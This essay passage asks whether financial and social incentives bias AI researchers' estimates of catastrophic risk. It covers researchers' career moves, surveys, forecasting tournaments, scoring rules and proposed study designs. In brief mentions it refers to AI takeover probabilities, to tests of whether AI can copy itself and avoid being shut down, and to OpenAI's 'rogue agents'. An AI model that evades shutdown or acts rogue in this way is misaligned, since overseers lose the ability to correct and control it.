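Researchers who join AI companies or become more optimistic seldom make the news. A safety researcher who lowers her risk estimate from 20% to 5% may change projects without telling anyone outside her team, whereas Coxon's resignation over the risk of human extinction reached 115 million views. The lack of famous cases is therefore weak evidence that few researchers become more optimistic.

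Jan Leike's case fits the accusation against shareholders better than Hubinger's does. In 2023, while helping to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, he put p(doom) between 10% and 90%, without defining exactly what counted as doom. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. In January 2026 he wrote that the alignment problem was not solved but looked increasingly solvable. By then he had spent about twenty months at Anthropic, whose value was rising steeply, and his new opinion suited the interests of both a shareholder and the leader of a research team whose job was to solve the problem.

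Leike might also have been right about the evidence, since models had been doing better in tests of their behaviour. Hubinger, who worked at the same company and could see much the same results, had been more pessimistic about the same problem only two months earlier. Both men had an interest in Anthropic's success, so that interest can't easily explain their disagreement. Leike also hadn't stopped worrying, since he signed *Pacing the Frontier* six months later.

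Alex Turner, another safety researcher, gave up a source of status rather than money when he rejected a popular use of his own work. In 2021 he and several colleagues published a proof that, under certain conditions, the best strategy for most goals keeps many options open. Many people cited it as mathematical support for the fear that advanced AI would seek power. Turner came to think this was a mistake, because the theorem concerns perfectly optimal behaviour and is little guide to how real systems behave after training. He later argued that many well-known arguments that AI would cause extinction were wrong, and expressed regret about how people had used his result.

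Turner's statement went against his own interest, and it gave people less reason to worry about AI. Researchers build careers on their best-known work, and Turner told his field, where most of his colleagues were worried, that his had misled people. A critic could point to the job he took at Google DeepMind, but he had begun to publish his doubts while he was still at a university, so the job can't have caused them.

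Matthew Barnett moved further from the safety field. He worked at Epoch AI, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's money, and left in 2025 to help found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs as completely as possible. This gave him a large financial interest in rapid AI progress. But he had argued publicly since 2023 that language models' grasp of human values was good news for safety, which many safety researchers disputed. He was therefore already disagreeing with much of his field while its main funder was indirectly paying him, before he had shares in Mechanize that could explain his view.

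Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic would be the cleanest comparison, since he had published a detailed estimate beforehand. But he gave his double-digit estimate on the day he announced the move, too early for the job to have affected it. Even now, such a move changes only some of a person's incentives. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Someone who leaves a safety charity for Anthropic earns much more but can keep the same friends, who may still expect her to worry about AI risk.

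The table compares when each person's opinion changed with when their incentives did.

| Person | Change of incentive | What happened to their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google, 2023 | Became alarmed shortly before leaving |
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, 2024 | Worried before he joined |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic, 2026 | Apparently worried before he joined |
| Hubinger | Joined Anthropic, 2023 | Worried before he joined and since |
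| Turner | Joined Google DeepMind | Became more sceptical before he joined |
| Barnett | Left Epoch AI for his own company, 2025 | Publicly optimistic about two years before |
| Leike | Joined Anthropic, 2024 | Became more hopeful after he joined |

In most of these cases the person formed the opinion first, then found work that suited it or left work that didn't, as selection would predict. Only Leike's opinion shifted in the direction his new incentives favoured after they had begun, and he also had new evidence. Seven well-known people are far too few to measure any effect, and each of them could have anticipated a career move while still forming their opinion.

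### What a costly warning is worth

A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker sacrifices something to give it, as the Bayes calculation in the first section showed. But that calculation considered a single speaker who wasn't selected for what she said, whereas the people who resign in protest are heavily selected for their views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a company's 5,000 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the rest put it at 2%. The average is about 2.5%. If ten of the 50 resign in protest over two years, the public will hear ten sincere warnings from people who made great sacrifices to give them, and could easily conclude that most insiders expect disaster.

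Speaking out is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich, so what a person has left matters more than the size of the forfeited sum, which news reports tend to emphasise. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family had. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer, so some of them could probably now lose millions without changing how they live.

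Those who leave then acquire new incentives. Coxon plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps on AI safety, where his resignation would help him get hired. He would also still depend indirectly on the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant, and that further funding on this scale depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Not everyone who leaves gains a career from it, though. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He said he hoped to study poetry and become invisible for a while, so a wish for funding or status is a poor explanation of his letter.

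The immediate rewards of resigning can't explain why someone was alarmed enough to consider it. But incentives could explain why she is still alarmed five years later, when her friends, income and reputation may all depend on her having been right to leave.

### Sincere people who may be wrong

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for large language models, accepts such testimony as evidence of what insiders think but not as evidence that they are right, since people can give up a fortune for a false belief.

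The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to how news reports decide who counts as an expert on AI. Someone who trains models knows a great deal about what they can do in tests. But whether those models could defeat every human attempt to stop them also depends on armies, power grids and politics, which Coxon did not study at work. He and his colleagues also heard the same arguments from one another, so their warnings are not independent.

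On the other hand, insiders know some relevant things that nobody else does. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, cites a single research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens (the pieces of words in which companies measure AI output) in about 36 hours. He calculates that this is roughly ten times what someone could get in the same time by using a $200-a-month subscription to its limit. The run also used a model that no customer could buy. An outsider who judges AI by the public version might be too calm because he is looking at an older and weaker system.

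Paul Christiano's recent statement has the same strengths and limits. He wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, and left OpenAI in 2021. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He now expects the danger sooner, but we can't tell whether he thinks it is larger, because "meaningful" could mean 5% or 40%.

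### The accusations these cases weaken

The cases count most against the theory that staff talk about extinction to advertise their employers. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, Kokotajlo was ready to lose his OpenAI equity, and Mills's sources accused their own executives of caring too much about profit. A company may still profit from warnings by its chief executive, who gives up less by making them and can phrase them to suit investors.

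Hinton acknowledged the danger after a lifetime in the field, and Hubinger did so while he still worked for Anthropic. Their statements also refute the simplest version of the opposite accusation, that nobody with shares or a career in AI can admit the danger. But the accusation is mostly about thousands of employees who have said nothing in public, and people with a lot to lose could stay silent whether they privately think the risk is high or low.

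These cases barely weaken the accusation that incentives inflate safety researchers' estimates of AI risk. Hubinger and Carlsmith moved from non-profit salaries to company pay and didn't give low estimates, which is slight evidence against the idea that grants alone keep estimates high. But people who warn about AI risk have usually moved towards the safety field or were in it from the start, so we can't tell from their testimony whether the field's friendships and sense of purpose inflate its members' estimates. Turner and Barnett are more relevant, because they became sceptical while they were still in or close to the field. Their cases show that its members can change their minds, but not how many others would have done so if they had had less to lose.

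## Whether any test can separate incentive from knowledge

A few well-known people's job changes can't show whether incentives affect the estimates of whole groups. That requires a test whose result depends on whether incentives or knowledge shaped the estimates. Some people wouldn't look for such a test because they think arguments about motives should be dropped altogether.

### The objection that motives fit anything

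Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) makes the best case for dropping arguments about bias. Alexander argued that anyone can find a bias behind any opinion. A critic could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People can also invent biases. "Anti-tech populism" might distort someone's views on regulating technology companies, or it might just be a rude name for wanting to regulate them.

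Estimates of AI risk are easy to explain away by pointing to the researcher's incentives. A critic can attribute an estimate of 30% to her grants, 0.1% to her shares, and 5% to her wish to look sensible. If incentives could explain any estimate she gave, her actual estimate is no evidence that they influenced her.

Alexander also pointed out that people notice the biases that work against their own side. When experimenters showed partisans a video about Israel and the Palestinians that was meant to be neutral, each side thought it favoured the other. We should therefore expect people who worry about AI risk to notice the stock options of those who dismiss it, and sceptics to notice the grants of those who worry.

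Alexander's hardest problem is that the people with the most at stake are often the best informed. He imagines a scientist debating the dangers of cigarettes with a tobacco executive, and King Edward debating with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England. The executive's stake seems a good reason to trust him less, but the Jew's does not. Alexander could not find a clear principle for telling such cases apart, and suspected that most people choose whichever rule suits their side. The same problem arises in judging whether incentives bias estimates of AI risk.

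Correctly accusing someone of bias doesn't refute their argument. In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May suspects intellectuals of motivated reasoning when they criticise AI, but accepts that this doesn't refute their criticisms. Thinking it did would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from. In a letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng accused alarmed researchers of seeking attention, but also wrote that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

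### Why outsiders still have to judge the speaker

Ng's advice suits people who can follow the substance. A member of Congress with a week to prepare for a vote can't work out whether training is likely to produce deceptive models, so she has to decide whose word to take. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He said she can consider their interests and biases, along with their track records and the opinions of other experts. Considering their interests is not a fallacy here, because she is judging testimony rather than an argument.

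Motives can also matter when everything the experts say is true. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will land tails about 100 times, so someone who reports only the tails can make about 100 true statements and still give listeners a false idea of the coin. A safety group could likewise test a model 10,000 times and publish only the 100 worst answers. Readers can ask how many tests the group ran, but they can't ask about experiments that nobody wanted to try.

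Judging experts may itself require expertise. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what we should do if all the experts may be biased, or if we don't know which of them are. This describes AI risk fairly well. Another philosopher has argued that criteria like Goldman's for judging experts can't help novices, since only a real expert could apply them reliably. To see that grants have distorted a researcher's estimate, a listener needs some idea of what she would have said without them, which is more or less what he was trying to find out.

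Alexander himself accepted accusations of bias when they tell people something new, when someone can measure the bias, or when a less biased source exists. A reader might well be surprised to learn that the person who declared a model safe owns $9 million of the company's shares. The bias is harder to measure, because the experiments that randomly assigned incentives did not concern AI. A less biased source is even harder to find. Superforecasters have weaker incentives than AI experts but know less about AI, and most people who know as much as the experts have similar jobs.

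So the objection succeeds against someone who alleges bias after hearing an estimate he dislikes, but not against a critic who predicts in advance which groups will give higher estimates and by roughly how much, because their estimates could prove the critic wrong.

### Four groups that could settle the question

Suppose we could sort people by how much they know about AI and by whether their incentives favour high or low estimates. The table shows the average risk estimate each group would give under three explanations. All the numbers are invented.

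| Group | Only knowledge matters | Only incentives matter | Knowledge lowers estimates, incentives raise them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledge, rewarded for high estimates | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Less knowledge, rewarded for low estimates | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| More knowledge, rewarded for low estimates | 8% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Less knowledge, rewarded for high estimates | 1% | 8% | 16% |

A researcher who surveyed only the groups in the top two rows would find averages of 8% and 1% and could not tell which explanation was right, however many people they surveyed. In the last column, knowledge halves people's estimates and incentives multiply them by 16, so learning more about AI would make people less worried. Yet the top two rows are the same as when knowledge explains everything.

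The groups in the bottom two rows would. If knowledgeable people with a reward for low estimates averaged 4%, and less knowledgeable people with a reward for high ones averaged 2%, we could infer that knowledge multiplies estimates by four and incentives multiply them by two. Together these produce the eightfold gap between the top two rows. (This assumes that an incentive has the same effect on experts as on everyone else.)

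Real people easily fit the top two rows. A researcher at a safety non-profit that depends on grants belongs in the first, and an engineer who owns shares in an AI start-up and has never read the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe belongs in the second.

Far fewer people fit the bottom rows. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith come closest to combining more knowledge with a reward for low estimates, because both know the arguments well and work for Anthropic. Both have given estimates above 10%, which favours the knowledge explanation. But they are safety researchers, so they may have a financial reason to give low estimates, because of their shares, and also reasons to give high ones, because of their friends and their sense of purpose. Matthew Barnett, who left Epoch AI to found a company that automates jobs, also knows the arguments and profits from rapid progress, and he is fairly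 optimistic.

People who know less but are rewarded for high estimates include press officers and fundraisers at safety organisations, consultants who sell compliance with safety laws, and video makers paid by safety organisations. Hank Green accepted sponsorship from ControlAI and still leaned towards thinking extinction was a silly idea, but one sponsored episode is a small reward. Nobody seems to have surveyed the others. Many of them probably chose the work because they were already worried, so even a good survey would have to account for selection.

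With so few usable people in the bottom rows, researchers have mostly tried to change the conditions under which people give their estimates.

### Named and anonymous answers

A researcher could test for strategic reporting by asking AI experts for their risk estimates, promising anonymity to a random half and publishing the names of the rest. Higher anonymous estimates would show that experts understate the risk in public, but the test would not detect motivated reasoning or selection.

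Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI risk. The closest evidence is a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term questions about AI, most of them at safety organisations or frontier labs. They answered anonymously, though they could name their employer. Their median estimate was 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A reader who had collected about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public, found that the survey's results would rank about fourth highest. Another reader suspected that researchers tone down their public estimates to avoid looking strange. He had noticed himself giving lower probabilities for the early arrival of powerful AI to people who might be put off by high ones.

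However, three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than the 44-person survey. One of them asked 75 people about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse. Its median was 10%, although the broader question should have produced a higher figure than the 44-person survey's. The two surveys reached different people. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in the 44-person survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the 75-person survey. In the 44-person survey, the median was 70% among the institute's staff and 26% among OpenAI's. Such a difference would be expected from either incentives or selection, and it could easily hide any effect of anonymity.

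The 2022 tournament gives a little more evidence against strategic reporting. A participant commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled that most of his teammates used anonymous usernames. The organisers knew everyone's identity, but few participants could have hoped to impress their colleagues. The experts still gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters.

Lab employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially if the questionnaire asks for their employer and job. Survey researchers sometimes address this with randomised response. Each person privately flips a coin before answering the question "Is your estimate above 10%?" Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so a yes reveals little about any individual. If 70% say yes, 50 of those 70 points come from the coin and the other 20 come from the half who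 got tails, so about 40% of people have estimates above 10%. The coin adds noise, so the survey would need about three and a half times as many respondents to be as precise as one that asked directly.

### Paying people to be accurate

Anonymity gives people no reason to question what they sincerely believe, but a reward for accuracy might. Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a score of

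*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She can't change *q*(1 − *q*), so she does best by making *p* equal to *q*, which means stating what she believes. If she believes 20% and states 5%, her expected score rises from 0.16 to 0.1825.

This reward is weak for small probabilities. Someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% but states the experts' 3% expects her score to rise by only 0.0262², or about 0.0007. If the organisers took $1,000 off her prize for each point, she would expect to lose 69 cents by exaggerating.

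Rewarding forecasters for accuracy encourages them to understate the risk of extinction. Suppose the organisers promise to pay in 2101 for forecasts of whether humanity will survive until 2100. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay or be paid. If it survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of *p* receives a penalty of *p*², so she does best by stating 0% whatever she believes.

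Someone who fears extinction from AI could bet on it by taking her winnings in advance. A sceptic might give her $100 today, and she would pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. But this amounts to a loan at 7.2% interest a year. Someone with expensive credit card debt should accept it even if she thinks the risk is zero, and someone who can borrow at 4% should refuse it unless she thinks extinction within the decade is fairly likely. Whether someone takes such a bet therefore depends as much on her finances as on her beliefs.

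### Paying people to predict one another

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends adding rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The main method is reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with good records, dividing them into separate groups, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to match them is to look for it too.

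They acknowledge that this doesn't always work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Any of these would win the prize, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, they have to do it too to win.

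A simple model shows how the method could reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster cares both about the truth, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best answer is the weighted average

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster is rewarded partly for matching the average of the other forecasts. If she thinks the others have honest, independent information, she expects their average to be close to her own estimate, so she states what she believes. But if she believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and gives matching them three times the weight of stating her belief, her best answer is (2% + 3 × 10%) / 4 = 8%. If grants or shares have biased the whole comparison group, this reward spreads the bias to people who did not have it.

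Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that reciprocal scoring also encourages teams to ignore secret knowledge that they don't expect other teams to have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But searching won't uncover an unreleased model's test results, so an engineer who has seen them would earn more by forecasting as if she had not. Her forecast would then leave out knowledge that might justify a higher estimate.

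Paying people to match a panel of superforecasters worked nearly as well as paying them for accuracy on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They analysed 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and a control group could win only by lottery. Compared with the control group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower among people paid for accuracy, 0.52 lower among those paid to match the panel, and 0.34 lower in the control group itself. On a secondary measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, paying for accuracy worked slightly better.

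This shows that people make an effort when paid to match a competent panel. It doesn't show that the method removes bias, because the participants had no reason to prefer a high or low oil price. The superforecasters had also already proved themselves on similar questions, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for all questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. The organisers rewarded the predictions of these medians, so participants could win without changing their own estimates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared everyone's estimates with those of the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts.

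| AI risk by 2100, median | All experts | Best-predicting experts | All superforecasters | Best-predicting superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

This is limited evidence that the best judges are the least worried, because these best-predicting groups contain only five experts and 16 superforecasters. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting one another. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. An expert who shared their outlook would have predicted them well without knowing more about AI.

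In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander accepts that the tournament relied mostly on people's honesty rather than on incentives. He thinks that when people have no incentive either way, we eventually have to trust reasonable people with good records. This is sensible for superforecasters, but whether experts have such incentives is disputed.

### Track records on nearer questions

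Accurate forecasts about 2025 might be a reason to trust a forecaster's estimates about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up has found no link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, based on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. If the most accurate quarter of participants had also been the most worried, knowledge would have looked like a better explanation for high estimates.

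The AI experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change rather than better knowledge. In the same follow-up, climate experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median climate expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts had forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

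The institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. If skill made so little difference to the scores, they can't be a very good guide to who is skilled.

More basically, a good track record can't rule out bias from incentives, because someone who exaggerates only when nobody can check will still do well on the questions people can check. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk were extreme only about the distant future. That pattern is consistent with such exaggeration, but also with a sincere expectation of trouble after 2050.

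More results will arrive in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the experts' Brier score will be 0.83 and the superforecasters' 0.98, a large difference for a single question. If he does not, the scores will be 0.008 and 0.0001, and we will learn almost nothing about which group forecasts better.

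### What eight weeks of debate changed

If worried people know something that sceptics don't, telling the sceptics should raise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an eight-week debate, and only the worried group's median estimate moved noticeably. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that even this change is hard to credit to the debate. Six of the worried group's eleven members lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

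Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Disagreement about how capable AI will become doesn't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave an 88% chance.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the most informative they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a worried person and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, which means the participants expected about 95% of their disagreement to remain.

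The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

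An incentive could still have influenced the groups' views. A funder has little reason to pay today for research on a danger four centuries away, so grants reward belief in an early catastrophe more than belief in a distant one. But the groups also reasoned differently in ways not obviously connected to money. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worried participants began by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

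The choice of participants limits what we can learn about incentives from the debate. All eleven worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. The debate therefore mostly compared more knowledgeable people who were rewarded for high estimates with less knowledgeable people who weren't. The two sceptical specialists were the only exceptions, too few to separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge.

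Personality is another possible explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and answered more emails, and some early readers suspected that the worried group was more open to new experiences. A commenter on the 2022 tournament similarly suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to entertain strange ideas, since 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. That willingness would raise their estimates even if neither knowledge nor incentives had any effect.

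A better version of the debate would recruit worried people who own shares in AI companies and sceptical people who live on safety grants, though it would be hard to find eleven of each. An easier experiment would be for debating societies to randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion on AI extinction, then ask for their private estimates, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with other subjects. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would at least show whether arguing a side shifts people's beliefs about AI risk more than their beliefs about subjects such as passports.

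### Following the same people

The best design would follow the same people while their incentives change. Researchers would ask each person for an estimate before and after the change, then compare how much it moved with how much estimates moved among similar people whose incentives stayed the same. The comparison matters because everyone's estimates may shift when a new model comes out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees who receive a large grant of shares lower their average estimate from 12% to 9% over a year, while similar colleagues who receive none go from 12% to 11%. The odds fall by 27% in the first group, to 0.73 of their starting value, and by 9% in the second, to 0.91. Dividing the first fraction by the second (0.73 / 0.91 = 0.80) suggests that the shares lowered the odds by a fifth.

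Surveying the same people twice requires fewer participants than comparing employers does, because each person's earlier answer serves as a baseline. If the odds people give typically rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7 between surveys for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 33 people in each group to detect a halving of the odds and about 315 to detect a fall of a fifth, at the usual standards for statistical significance and power.

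Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was a good opportunity to test whether owning shares lowers employees' estimates of AI risk, but nobody seems to have published a survey of its staff's estimates from before it. Another opportunity will come when eligible employees can sell more of their shares after the company's annual results. If owning shares had been lowering their estimates, those who sell should become more worried. Researchers would have to compare employees by whether they were allowed to sell, not by whether they did, because the most worried people may sell first.

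The company's donation scheme allows a cleaner comparison, because it matches pledged shares more generously for staff hired before 17 May 2024. Someone who joined in April 2024 and someone who joined that June know roughly the same amount about AI, but the April hire's charities have more to gain from a high share price. The weakness is that probably few people joined so close to the cutoff.

Safety grants allow a similar test. A funder that ranks applications could ask every applicant for a risk estimate, promise not to show it to the people making the decisions, and ask again two years later. Applicants who narrowly won a grant should resemble those who narrowly missed one. If the winners' estimates rose relative to the losers', the most likely cause would be the money or the way of life it paid for. Funders could improve the test further by choosing at random among applications they consider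 equally good.

No one seems to have run any of these before-and-after comparisons on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel comes closest because it surveys the same people every month, but it began with only 20 employees of leading AI companies. To test the effect of incentives, it would need several times as many, a regular question about catastrophe, and a record of who had changed jobs, received shares or lost a grant. It would also have to keep surveying people after they resigned, or the most alarmed would drop out of the results just as their incentives changed.

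The companies and funders that could make such studies possible have their own interests. AI companies control access to their staff and may not want to publish a finding that owning shares makes employees complacent. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the reciprocal scoring experiments and the debate, and its successor, Coefficient Giving, would be an obvious sponsor for a study of whether its own grants raise risk estimates. Researchers could guard against the influence of these interests by publishing their predictions and methods before collecting answers, and by including critics of the funder in the team that analyses the answers.
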